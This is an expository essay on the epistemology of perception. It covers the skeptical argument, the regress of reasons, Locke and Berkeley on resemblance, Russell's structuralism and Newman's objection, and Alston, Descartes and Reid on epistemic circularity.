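# Must reasoning begin by trusting experience? Perception, idealism, realism and the grounds of belief

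## The skeptical argument and the kinds of starting point

The epistemology of perception asks how the senses can give people knowledge, or at least reasonable beliefs, about the world around them. The old problem at its centre is that almost everything a person believes about the world seems to come from experience, and any test of experience uses more experience. Some philosophers have concluded that reasoning has to start from a premise nobody can prove, that there is a world outside the mind and that the senses report it more or less correctly. Others think reasoning can do without that premise, or needs only a weaker one.

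Someone walks into a kitchen, sees a cup on the table, and comes to believe that there is a cup there. If a friend asks why she believes it, she will answer that she can see it. If the friend presses her, she can pick the cup up, pour water into it, or ask the friend to look as well. Each of these gives her something more to see, feel or hear. So far as she can tell, her belief and every check on it rest on how things seem to her.

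"Experience" will mean how things seem to a subject in seeing, hearing, touching and so on, whether or not they are that way. In *The Epistemology of Perception*, Siegel and Silins use the example of a jar of mustard in a fridge, and they count a person who hallucinates the jar as having a visual experience too, though she sees nothing. The external world is a reality that would exist whether or not the person whose knowledge is in question experienced it. Realism is the view that cups and tables exist independently of any mind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* treats as common sense. Idealism is the view that reality, or the world we perceive, is fundamentally mental or made of first-person states. An idealist can still accept an external world in the sense above, for instance one that consists of other minds.

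Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. Knowledge requires more, including at least truth. If the cup is a realistic painting on the tabletop, the woman in the kitchen is justified in believing that there is a cup, but she does not know it. Most philosophers accept that a false belief can be justified. Fumerton, in *Foundationalism*, gives the example of justifiably believing that someone's name is Harry when it isn't, though he notes that Clayton Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson now deny that false beliefs can ever be justified. A defeater is information that removes or weakens justification a person would otherwise have. For example, someone who seems to see a pool in the desert but knows how rare water is there should suspect a mirage.

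### The argument in four steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* reconstructs the traditional case against perceptual belief roughly as follows.

1. In perception, the mind has nothing directly before it except appearances.
2. Without a good reason to think appearances accurate, a person has no justification for her perceptual beliefs.
3. Nobody has such a reason.
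4. So nobody has justification for any perceptual belief.

Philosophers usually support step 1 with a skeptical hypothesis, a situation in which experience is just as it is now but ordinary beliefs about the world are false. The woman might be having a lifelong dream, or she might be a brain in a vat, with a machine stimulating her sensory cortex exactly as a real cup would. It seems, then, that in the kitchen she has before her mind only what she would share with the dreamer and the brain. The support for step 3 is that evidence about the accuracy of the senses comes through the senses. She may point out that no laboratory can yet stimulate a brain so precisely, but she learned this through her senses, by reading and listening.

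Steps 2 and 3 together entail the conclusion. Step 1 is meant to make step 2 plausible, because if all she has is an appearance that could mislead her, she needs some reason to trust it. Denying step 1 is therefore not enough to answer the argument. Direct realists, who hold that perception puts the cup itself before the mind, deny step 1, and so do idealists, who hold that the cup is itself something mental, but neither denial refutes step 2. A direct realist may hold that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are quite different mental states, and still have to grant that each state, taken alone, might support no more than "I am either seeing a cup or hallucinating one."

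Step 2 can also be supported without assuming that appearances stand between mind and world. Suppose someone predicts that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on his palm is short. Most people would reject the prediction unless the palm reader had some reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* draws a principle of inferential justification from cases like this. To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person must be justified in believing the evidence, and also justified in believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. If the woman infers the cup from a belief about how things look, step 2 follows directly from the principle. Many philosophers reject the principle's second requirement as far too strong. They suspect that it confuses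 having a good reason with being able to show that one has it.

Any non-skeptical theory of perception has to deny step 2, step 3 or both. Descartes denied step 3. He thought he could prove that a perfect God exists, and infer from God's perfection that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. Bertrand Russell and Laurence BonJour denied it on the more modest ground that an external world best explains our experience. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can support one another without any of them being basic, also deny it, because they think ordinary scientific evidence about perception can count in favour of trusting the senses. Some philosophers deny step 2 because they think an experience of a cup justifies belief in the cup by itself, as long as there are no defeaters. Reliabilists deny it because they think a belief's justification depends on whether the process that produced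 it tends to produce true beliefs. Others deny both steps, holding that a person who really sees a cup thereby has a reason that no hallucinator has.

Step 3 is also ambiguous. It could concern this appearance, appearances in general, or every appearance without exception. The woman may have excellent reasons to trust her eyes right now (the light is good, she has slept, the friend agrees), so the skeptic's point mainly challenges her trust in appearances as a whole.

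### The regress of reasons

The skeptic's question about the senses is one case of a question that arises for any belief. Klein, in *Infinitism*, presents it as a repeated request for reasons. A person gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. Either the reasons never run out, and she seems to gain nothing by giving them; or some reason repeats, and she has argued in a circle; or she stops at a reason that she has no reason for, and the stopping point looks arbitrary.

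The classical version is in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Sextus probably lived in the second or third century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) notes that his school questioned the rationality of belief, whereas modern skeptics question the possibility of knowledge. He applied the argument to objects of sense in particular. Suppose people disagree about something they see. If they settle it by something else they see, that too needs confirming, and so on without end. If they settle it by an argument, people dispute arguments as well, and if the argument relies on the senses, they are reasoning in a circle. If someone simply assumes what he needs, an opponent who assumes the opposite is equally credible. Sextus added that if assuming things were any help, one might as well assume the point in dispute.

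Aristotle rejected two of these outcomes in *Posterior Analytics*. He argued that nobody can go through infinitely many things, and that a proof cannot be circular because its premises must be prior to its conclusion and more familiar, and nothing can be prior to itself or more familiar than itself. So if there is understanding by proof, there is also understanding without proof. Foundationalists still argue this way. They hold that some beliefs have immediate justification, which does not rest on justification for any other belief, and that everything else a person reasonably believes depends on those. Pain is the stock example, since someone in pain needs no further evidence to be justified in believing that she is. The argument works by elimination, and coherentists and infinitists each dispute one of the eliminations. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that justification has foundations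 if there is any justification, which a determined skeptic can accept.

Klein, an infinitist, challenges the idea that a chain of reasons can properly stop at a foundation. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no support. Nobody holds this view, because nobody sees why Wednesday beliefs should be more likely to be true. A good stopping point must therefore have some property that makes its truth more likely, and Klein says that once a person can cite that property, she has given a further reason and the regress continues. The foundationalist's natural answer is that the belief must have the property, but the believer need not cite it. Klein replies that once someone has raised the question, a believer who has no answer is less entitled to carry on as before. The Wednesday case does seem to establish that not just any stopping point will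 do, but not that the believer must know what makes hers a good one. Much of the later argument about perception depends on whether she must.

### Three premises about the world

People who say we must "trust experience" may have any of three claims in mind. The existence premise is that there is an external world. The reliability premise is that perception mostly produces true beliefs about it. The resemblance premise is that experience is like the external world, in its qualities or structure.

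The existence premise is by far the weakest. It would be true even if the woman were a brain in a vat, since the vat would exist, and it does nothing to support her belief about the cup.

A sense can be reliable even if its experiences do not resemble what they represent. Suppose a person senses temperature by hearing tones in a scrambled order, with a high note at ten degrees, a low one at eleven and a middling one at twelve. Having grown up with this, she nearly always forms true beliefs about how warm things are. But heat is not like a sound, and the order of her notes does not match the order of the temperatures. Her tones correspond to temperatures only in that different temperatures go with different tones, which is far less than people usually mean by resemblance.

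Experience can also resemble the world without being a reliable guide to it. A lifelong dreamer might live in a world of solid, coloured objects laid out in space, just like the ones in the dream. The dreamer's experience would resemble the world very closely, but almost every belief the dreamer formed about what was nearby would be false.

The skeptic's step 3 concerns whether experience is reliable, not whether it resembles its objects. This helps realists somewhat, since many of them long ago gave up the claim that experiences resemble objects, at least in qualities such as color. Sense-datum theorists, now few, held that when something looks blue to a person, there is an inner object that really is blue. On the more common view today, an experience represents a cup as blue without itself being blue, much as the word "blue" can be printed in black.

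### Four ways to hold a starting point

Starting from a claim can also mean different things. The woman in the kitchen might believe the reliability premise and reason that because her senses are mostly accurate and it looks to her as if there is a cup, there probably is one. She might instead accept the premise without evidence, as an engineer assumes for an afternoon that a gauge works because nobody can test everything at once. She would then be relying on the premise without claiming to have established it.

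The starting point might instead be a rule she follows. Roderick Chisholm took it as a fundamental principle that if a person is justified in believing that something appears to her to be so, she has some justification for believing that it is so. She moves from the first belief to the second without using any claim about the reliability of her senses as a reason. Critics, borrowing Russell's phrase "theft over honest toil", complain that Chisholm assumed the answer he wanted.

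Finally, the starting point might be a fact about her that she need not believe, as reliabilists hold. Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs, whether or not the believer is aware of this. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the early visual cortex, can judge correctly where things are while reporting no experience of them. On a simple version of reliabilism, their judgments are justified.

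Sextus's objection to bare assumptions applies most strongly when the starting point is a believed premise, because someone who asserts a premise without argument invites an opponent to assert the contrary. It applies less when the starting point is a mere fact, since nobody has asserted anything. But someone who wonders whether her senses are reliable gets little reassurance from hearing that her beliefs are justified if her senses are reliable.

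### Why not everything can be a premise

Lewis Carroll's short dialogue, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, raises a problem for the idea that rules are just unstated premises, all of which a careful reasoner would write down. The dialogue is now a classic of the philosophy of logic, though it drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017).

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, but asks why it should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles then needs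 (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too. Months later Achilles is still writing, with a thousand and one steps recorded and, by the Tortoise's estimate, several million more to come.

Achilles treats the step from premises to conclusion as one more premise, and however many he adds, there is still a step to take. Logic teachers usually conclude that a rule of inference differs from a statement. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, traces this response from Russell, who insisted on the difference between "therefore" and "implies", through many later philosophers. She also points out that it leaves unclear what following a rule amounts to. If following a rule is only a disposition to reason in a certain way, the account seems to restate what needed explaining. If it means having the rule in mind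 and being guided by it, then applying the general rule to a particular case looks like a further inference, and the regress threatens to return. Pavese proposes that to argue by a rule is to presuppose that the rule is valid, which means that every argument involves a kind of taking for granted.

Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, is more cautious. Many philosophers have concluded that knowing a logical rule cannot consist in believing anything. She resists some of the arguments for this conclusion, arguing that a person can see that one particular thing follows from another without first applying a general law.

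The same thing can happen in the kitchen. The woman says that it looks as if there is a cup, so there is one. The friend asks her to add the premise that if it looks that way, it is that way. She adds it, and the friend asks why those two premises should lead her to the cup. At some point she has to draw the conclusion. Carroll's regress shows that some of what reasoning needs cannot be a premise, but it does not show that the reliability of the senses is one of those things. A person could believe that the senses are reliable and apply ordinary logic to that premise. Nor does the regress show that a rule needs no defence merely because it is a rule, since the palm reader follows a rule too.

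### Degrees of belief

So far belief has been all or nothing. Many of the arguments about skeptical hypotheses use degrees of confidence instead, with Bayes's rule to say how evidence should change them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H) is the prior probability, the confidence a person has in H before taking E into account, and P(H | E) is the confidence she should have afterwards. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable it is overall, counting the cases where H is true and those where it is false.

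Suppose nine in ten of the cups in a shop window are china and the rest are wax. China cups show a sharp glint 80 per cent of the time and wax ones 20 per cent of the time. A customer sees a sharp glint on one cup. Her confidence that it is china should go from 0.9 to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), which is 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. Her confidence rises because a sharp glint is more likely on china than on wax.

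If the wax cups glint exactly as often as the china ones, the calculation gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9, which is the probability the customer started with. A skeptical hypothesis is like these wax cups, because skeptics design it to predict a person's experience at least as well as the ordinary view does. The experience therefore cannot raise the ordinary view's odds against it. The rule will not raise her confidence in the ordinary view, whether she began at 0.9 or 0.1. Nor does the rule determine which of those she should have begun with.

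## What it means for experience to resemble the world

In the best-known version of the resemblance premise, experience is like the world in some respects and unlike it in others. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, from the late seventeenth century, Locke uses "idea" for whatever a mind is immediately aware of, and "quality" for an object's power to produce an idea. A snowball, for example, can produce ideas of white, cold and round. Locke thought the idea of round resembles something in the snowball, but the ideas of white and cold do not. He called solidity, size, shape, motion and number primary qualities, and colours, sounds, tastes, smells and warmth secondary ones. Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls Locke's few pages on this the most influential in the history of the distinction, but also quotes John Mackie's 1976 remark that philosophers widely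 believed that whatever Locke had said about it was wrong.

Locke's reasons came partly from the physics of his day. However many times someone divides a grain of wheat, each piece still has a size and a shape, so he took these qualities to be inseparable from matter. He also thought that bodies act on one another only by pushing. A violet must then make us see blue by means of particles too small to see, and only their size, shape, number and motion could explain the effect. Blue as it appears to us is no more like those motions than pain is like the movement of the blade that causes it. Locke also points out that a fire that feels warm at one distance hurts closer up. Nobody supposes that the pain is in the fire, so he asks what reason there is to think the warmth is.

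Locke's most famous case is a bowl of lukewarm water. Someone with one cold hand and one hot hand puts both into it, and the water feels warm to the cold hand and cold to the hot one. The same water cannot be both warm and cold, so the two feelings cannot both be copies of something in it. Locke explained this by supposing that warmth in a hand is a motion of its tiny parts. If the particles of the water move faster than those of one hand and slower than those of the other, the water speeds up the motion in the first hand and slows it in the second. He thought this never happens with shape, since no object feels round to one hand and square to the other.

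Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), replied that the same reasoning applies to shape, because a thing's apparent shape varies with the position of the eye. A coin looks round from above and oval from the side. If the two hands show that warmth is not in the water, the two viewpoints should show that shape is not in the coin. He conceded that such arguments show only that the senses do not reveal an object's true shape or colour, not that it has none.

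Variation between observers does not separate shape from warmth, because apparent shape and felt warmth both vary in an orderly way. A coin looks different from different positions, but its shape and the viewer's position together predict every look. Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, compared the real shape of a thing to a formula for its appearances. An architect who knows the measurements of a house can draw it from any angle, and can roughly work out the measurements after viewing it from several. Similarly, the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, but the temperatures of the water and of each hand predict these feelings. If Locke's distinction between qualities like shape and qualities like warmth survives, it is because a coin could actually have the roundness it seems to have, whereas the motion of particles is nothing like a feeling of warmth.

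### The likeness principle

Berkeley had a more ambitious argument, which rests on the claim that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". Commentators call this claim the likeness principle.

1. Colours, shapes and motions, as people perceive them, are ideas.
2. Ideas exist only in something that perceives them.
3. An idea can be like nothing but another idea.
4. Matter perceives nothing.
5. So nothing in matter is like the colours, shapes and motions that people perceive.

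Many commentators think Berkeley went further, and add two steps.

6. An idea represents a thing only by resembling it.
7. So no idea represents anything material.

The difference matters a good deal here. Step 5 would refute the resemblance premise for matter, but perception might still be reliable. Step 7 would leave nothing for perception to be reliable about, since no experience would be an experience of a material cup in the first place. (Berkeley thought that cups are themselves collections of ideas, so he did not regard this as a loss.)

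Premise 6 is the easiest to reject. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature without resembling it, because temperature regularly causes the height. Bartha (2022), in *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism*, points out that Berkeley never states premise 6, and that Locke would not have accepted it. Locke thought that ideas of shape resemble shapes, but not that they represent shapes by resembling them. Bartha argues that Berkeley meant to establish only step 5, partly because Berkeley went on to attack other conceptions of matter at length, which would have been pointless if he had already shown that nobody can represent matter.

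According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, Berkeley objected to a causal account on the grounds that believers in matter admit they cannot understand how a body could act on a mind. This objection seems weak, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right that it relieved pain.

Premise 3 is harder to assess because Berkeley says so little in its defence. He argues that if people can perceive the external things that ideas supposedly copy, those things are ideas. If people cannot perceive them, then a colour has to be like something invisible, and hardness like something nobody can touch. A follower of Locke can answer that people perceive external things by means of ideas, without those things being ideas. The second half of Berkeley's argument is persuasive about colour but much less so about shape. A geometer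 blind from birth knows what a square is, so being square does not seem to consist in looking a certain way.

Scholars have therefore tried to find Berkeley a better argument, and *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* (West, 2021) reviews the main attempts. Phillip Cummins, who named the principle, thought that Berkeley relied on a claim about families of qualities. Two things are alike only if they have qualities of the same family, as red and orange do, and if one member of a family exists only in minds, so do all the others. But the dispute between Locke and Berkeley is about whether the shapes people see belong to such a family. Kenneth Winkler looked instead to Berkeley's private notebooks, where he wrote that nobody can call two things alike before comparing them, and that a mind can compare only its own ideas. It doesn't follow that things nobody can compare are not alike.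 Two coins from the same mint, lying in different shipwrecks, are alike even if nobody ever compares them. Todd Ryan's version avoids this gap by making resemblance depend on an act of comparison, but then the two coins are not alike until someone compares them, which is hard to believe.

West objects that Berkeley never published the argument from comparison, and offers a different argument. A person who has an idea conceives all of its intrinsic properties. To be like something other than an idea, the idea would need an intrinsic property that nobody can conceive. So an idea can be like only another idea. One may doubt the first premise, because someone who glances at a speckled hen seems to experience more detail than she notices.

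A more basic question is what is supposed to resemble what. Locke wrote that a square is the same "in the mind or in the manna" (manna is a sweet dried sap, which people took as a laxative). If he meant that there is a small square object in the mind, few philosophers would now agree. But he may have meant that the shape an experience presents is the very shape the manna has, just as a written description can match a house without having any windows. On that reading, the experience need not share any property with the manna. Berkeley would reject this, because for him the shape an experience presents is an idea. So the argument depends on whether one can separate an experience from what it is an experience of. But a realist need not win this dispute. West notes that Thomas Reid and Mary Shepherd, two of Berkeley's best-known critics, accepted the likeness principle and still rejected his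 idealism.

### Resemblance in structure

Berkeley seems to have in mind the kind of likeness that holds between two reds. Things can also be alike in how their parts are related. Two collections, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that the first relation holds between two things exactly when the second holds between their partners. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, imagined a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. A line is nothing like an acquaintance, but the drawing and the group have the same structure.

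Three bowls of water at 10, 30 and 50 degrees Celsius might feel cold, warm and hot to a finger dipped briefly in each. The order of the feelings then matches the order of the temperatures, since one bowl is hotter than another exactly when it feels hotter. But the hot feeling is not itself at 50 degrees, and nothing in the water need be like the way it feels.

The match covers only order. The bowls are 20 degrees apart, but the step from cold to warm may not feel as large as the step from warm to hot. The match also assumes a single finger in a steady condition, since Locke's two hands feel the same bowl differently. If the skin of one hand is at 15 degrees and that of the other at 40, water at 30 degrees is 15 degrees warmer than the first and 10 degrees cooler than the second. The order of the two feelings matches the order of these differences between water and skin. So one has to specify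 which feature of the world an experience is supposed to resemble.

Russell argued that perception can tell us about the structure of unperceived things but nothing about their qualities: "it is only structure that we can validly infer". If one person saw red wherever another saw green, and vice versa, nobody could discover it and no harm would come of it. Even the structure we infer is rough. Russell assumed that when two simultaneous experiences differ, their causes differ too, but experiences that are exactly alike may also have different causes. A man looks the same from half a mile away whether or not he is frowning, and a glass of water that gives someone typhoid can look just like one that does not.

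Resemblance in structure seems to avoid Berkeley's objection, since a drawing and a group of friends can share a structure without sharing any quality, and perhaps an idea and a piece of matter can too. Russell did not prove that they do, but openly assumed that causes and effects have a certain similarity of structure when both are complex. This assumption does not favour matter over mind. Russell rejected the arguments for idealism, but he thought an idealist could interpret physics without difficulty, because the abstract features it describes might belong to a system of mental events.

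### Newman's objection

Newman found the theory attractive, but he argued that it leaves people knowing almost nothing about the unperceived world. If they know only its structure, they can say that some relation gives its contents that structure, but not which relation. And such a relation exists for any collection with the right number of members.

Suppose that an unperceived region contains four events, and that some relation links one of them to each of the other three and links no other pair. A drawing of this would be a star with three arms. A spoon, a button, a stamp and a key also form such a star, because Russell's logic counts any list of pairs as a relation, including the list spoon–button, spoon–stamp, spoon–key. Four things form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ or 64 possible lists. Four of these are stars, and three are rings, in which each thing has exactly two neighbours. All 64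 are available for any four things, so if we learn that some relation makes the region a star, we learn only that it has four things in it.

The previous section's example of a person who senses temperature by scrambled notes is a good test of what is left of the resemblance premise. Someone could list her notes in the order of the temperatures they stand for, as high, low, middling, and call that order a relation. Under that relation, her notes have the same structure as the temperatures. So if any relation counts, every code that gives each temperature its own note has the same structure as temperature, and resemblance in structure is no more than correspondence.

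Demopoulos and Friedman argue in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that if a physical theory claims only that there are some relations with a certain structure, then it is true as long as it is consistent, all its predictions about observation are correct, and the world has enough things in it. If an ordinary account of the world and a skeptical hypothesis that predicts the same experience were both put in this form, they could conflict only over how many things there are. Russell wanted to be a realist about the unperceived world, but this would leave almost nothing about it that we could be wrong about. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the challenge from Russell's theory to all causal theories of perception.

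### Which relations count

Newman anticipated the obvious reply that a list of pairs is not a genuine relation, and that the world's structure comes from genuine ones. If we put a red label on the spoon and blue labels on the button, the stamp and the key, then "has a label of a different colour" is a genuine relation, since there is more to it than a list, and it makes the same star. Nobody can stick labels on unperceived events, but anyone with a map of their structure can name them from it, and names work as well as labels. Newman's own example was the relation between things whose names come from different alphabets.

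Requiring an important relation instead of that trivial one is difficult, because on this theory we know only which things the relations hold between. A trivial relation and an important one may hold between exactly the same things. Importance would have to be a basic feature of the world that nobody can analyse, which Newman thought absurd. Rudolf Carnap, who met the same problem in his own work of 1928, accepted a similar idea. He limited his relations to "founded" ones, which correspond to something natural that people can experience, and suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, because they think it absurd to call such a notion logical. David Lewis later held that some properties and relations are objectively more natural than others. This is a more promising way to save the theory, but it requires assuming something about the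 world besides its structure.

Newman's solution was to accept that people know more than structure, because they must also know directly what one relation is. He suggested nearness in space and time, or something similar that he called causal proximity. Finding that an unperceived region is a star is then a real discovery, just like finding that the spoon is touching the other three things and that none of those touch each other. Russell agreed almost at once. In a letter that Demopoulos and Friedman reprint, he told Newman that his own claims to know only structure were "either false or trivial". He said he had always assumed that experiences and unperceived events can overlap, and that people can perceive overlapping. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed letter, so how Russell understood the challenge is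 still in dispute.

As Newman saw, this repair requires at least one relation to be the same among experiences as it is outside them. People first learn what nearness is from experiences that are near one another, and they then have to apply the notion to events that nobody experiences, even inside atoms. Berkeley's likeness principle, if it covers relations, rules out any such relation. Order in time looks like the best candidate, since one experience does come before another, but Russell doubted even this. He argued that at any moment a person has a present perception and a present memory, and infers the order of the original events from how these are related. Newman added that once someone has admitted direct knowledge of one relation, it is fair to ask why there should not be direct knowledge of other things that are not structure.

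### What reliable belief needs

A sensible resemblance premise would specify which relations in experience match relations in the world, and under what conditions. One such premise is that when one bowl of water feels hotter than another to the same hand, and the hand's condition hasn't changed, the first bowl usually is hotter. This claim is not trivial, because "hotter" does not just mean whatever relation would make the claim true. It leaves open whether anything in water is like the feeling of warmth, and Locke and Berkeley could both accept it, though they would disagree about what water is. But it adds little to a reliability premise that covers comparisons, because saying that felt order usually matches real order amounts to saying that beliefs formed by comparing how things feel are usually true.

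The reverse does not hold, as the person with the scrambled notes shows. Her case fits Russell's definition of objectivity, which says that a perception is more objective when a person can draw more correct conclusions from it about other events belonging to the same object. How correct those conclusions are depends partly on what the person has learned. For example, someone who has been short-sighted for years judges objects much better than someone whose sight has just deteriorated in the same way.

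The preserved order lets a person judge new cases. Someone who has felt water at 10, 30 and 50 degrees, and now feels something between warm and hot, can conclude that it is between 30 and 50 degrees without having felt that temperature before. The woman who knows her notes for 10, 11 and 12 degrees cannot predict the note for 13, because she has to learn each one separately by hearing it and checking a thermometer. But order is not enough for reliability. Someone whose hand has just been in snow may still rank the three bowls correctly while wrongly believing that the coldest is warm.

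So the woman needs a stable connection between notes and temperatures, even if the notes don't resemble the temperatures. If the notes came to indicate different temperatures overnight, her beliefs would be wrong in the morning, however careful she was. Her only evidence that the connection is stable comes from her memories of hearing notes and reading thermometers.

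## Checking the senses by means of the senses

The woman who hears temperatures as notes can test her notes against a thermometer, because she reads the thermometer with her eyes. People often check one sense against another in this way. Checking whether the senses as a whole are reliable is harder, because the person checking cannot take any of them for granted.

The American philosopher William Alston gave this difficulty its usual name, epistemic circularity, which means supporting the reliability of a source of belief with beliefs that come from that source. His *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) uses the example of someone who glances out of a kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person who wants to check this can look for himself, but then he relies on his own sight. If he asks a third person to look, he relies on her sight and on his own hearing. A camera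 might have filmed the garden, but someone has to watch the film. Machines could analyse the film and record the analysis, but eventually a person has to look at a screen or listen to a voice. If he catches the bird and holds it, he relies on touch as well.

Alston also imagines an ecology so advanced that scientists could work out that a goldfinch must have been there, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. But the scientists would have based their ecology on observations, and they would need more observations of this garden to apply it.

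Judging the senses by their general success, instead of checking single beliefs, still depends on using them. People who rely on their senses can predict and control a great deal, and they mostly agree about what is in front of them, which would be surprising if their senses were usually wrong. But they have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to other people to find out whether they agree.

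The simplest argument of this kind appeals to a track record. Someone collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 per cent are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. This isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because the conclusion is not one of the premises, which are all about such things as goldfinches and cups. But the person collecting the sample has to trust perception to get the premises.

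Alston does not think this makes the argument worthless. Suppose that an experience of a goldfinch by itself justifies belief in the goldfinch, as long as there are no defeaters. Then someone can be justified in believing each premise without being justified in believing that perception is reliable, and can go on to infer that it is. The argument could take a person from trusting her senses in practice to justifiably believing that they are reliable. But it could not persuade anyone who really doubted her senses, because she would doubt the premises too. If crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a gazer could likewise use the ball to compile an excellent record for it. In a later passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston says such a defence offers "a stone instead of bread", because people want to know which sources deserve their trust.

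### Alston's search for an independent defence

Alston (1993), in *The Reliability of Sense Perception*, examines the main arguments philosophers have given for trusting the senses. He concludes that every one either relies on perception for its premises or fails for some other reason.

Several of these arguments try to do without observation. Verificationists held that a statement about the world means something only if experience could count for or against it. On this view, it is meaningless to suggest that all our experience misleads us in a way that no experience could reveal. But few philosophers now accept such a strict test of meaning, and someone can apparently understand the story of the lifelong dream without knowing how to test it. Others argued from paradigm cases that, because children learn the word "cup" from examples, those examples must be cups, or the word would have no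 meaning. This may show that the word applies to something, but lifelong dreamers could also learn a word from examples in their dreams.

An argument inspired by Wittgenstein holds that if perception were unreliable, people could not share a language. Without a shared language there would be no language at all, and then nobody could ask whether perception is reliable. Since people do ask, perception must be reliable. Alston replies that pure thought cannot show that people need perception to share a language, because it cannot rule out that they are born with one. We know that children learn to speak from the people around them because we have watched and listened to children.

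Alston's book also considers theological arguments, and arguments that an accurate view of physical objects best explains the order in our experience. His survey does not prove that no independent defence is possible, and in 1986 he said that some argument from pure reason might succeed. But the main attempts had failed, mostly in the same way, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a successful defence.

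Alston's own reply in 1993 was practical. Nobody can think without some way of forming beliefs, and any replacement for the senses would also lack an independent defence. Perception is deeply rooted in our lives, and abandoning it would be extremely difficult. So it is rational to keep using it and, since using it involves treating it as reliable, to treat it as reliable.

A skeptic can accept all of this, including that it is sensible to keep perceptual beliefs, and still deny that they are justified. In *Reply to Critics* (1995), Alston largely gave up the argument, partly in response to questions from Alvin Plantinga. He had presented it as a foundation for trusting any way of forming beliefs, but it needs the premise that people rely on perception, which he knew from observing people. He now preferred to say that people have to start from the ways of forming beliefs they already have,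 and can adjust these when they conflict.

Using the senses to check the senses has some value because perception could have discredited itself. People have used their senses to discover colour blindness, mirages and the blind spot in each eye. They might have found that nearly everything they saw was similarly misleading and that hardly any prediction came true. Alston's book calls perception's success in such checks "significant self-support", as distinct from the trivial kind that any source could provide. This counts in perception's favour, though a coherent lifelong dream would support itself equally well.

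### Descartes and the truthful God

Descartes's *Meditations* (1641) contains the most famous attempt to defend the senses without using them. Descartes was certain that he existed as a thinking thing, and he noticed that he was certain only because he perceived this clearly and distinctly, with his intellect rather than his eyes. He proposed that whatever he perceived in this way was true. But a powerful enough deceiver might make him go wrong even when he added two and three, so he needed to rule one out.

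Descartes argued that he had an idea of a perfect being, that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents, and that only a perfect being could therefore have caused this one. He concluded that God exists and, being perfect, would not deceive him. Descartes was also strongly inclined to believe that his sensations came from bodies, and he had no way to discover that they came from anything else. If they did come from something else, God would be a deceiver. He concluded that bodies exist, but not that they are always as they look.

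Marin Mersenne, who gathered objections to the book before it was printed, and the theologian Antoine Arnauld both thought Descartes was reasoning in a circle. He was sure that God exists because he perceived it clearly and distinctly, but his reason for trusting clear and distinct perception was that God exists.

Descartes replied that he needed God only to guarantee conclusions he remembered having proved, because no one can doubt a clear proof while attending to it. This reply may remove the circle, but it leaves him trusting, without any guarantee, whatever he clearly perceives at the moment. Being unable to doubt a proof while thinking about it also does not show that the proof is sound. In the twentieth century, Harry Frankfurt suggested that Descartes had the more modest aim of showing that reason, when followed carefully, does not undermine itself. On this reading, Descartes was trying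 to do for reason roughly what significant self-support does for perception.

Bernard Williams thought the real trouble with Descartes's argument was its bad proofs of God's existence, not circularity. The premise about the causes of ideas is hard to believe now. But even if the proofs were good, Descartes would have shown only that the senses are trustworthy if reason is.

### Reid's parity argument

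The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid asked why he should believe reason more than perception. "They came both out of the same shop," he wrote, and if the maker had given him one faulty product, the other might well be faulty too.

Reason, memory and introspection seem to be in the same position as the senses. If someone doubts her memory of having had breakfast, she can look for dirty dishes in the sink. But she has to remember that the sink was empty last night, and that dishes do not get dirty by themselves. If she doubts her introspection about her own feelings, a brain scan might help, but scientists first had to match scans with what people reported about their feelings. Any argument for the reliability of reason uses reason. Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

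Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks this is probably true of perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning. If so, it seems arbitrary to demand an independent proof of reliability for the senses and not for the others. Alston, following Reid, calls this "undue partiality". The charge applies to Descartes, who largely trusted his own reasoning and then used it to argue that his senses were reliable.

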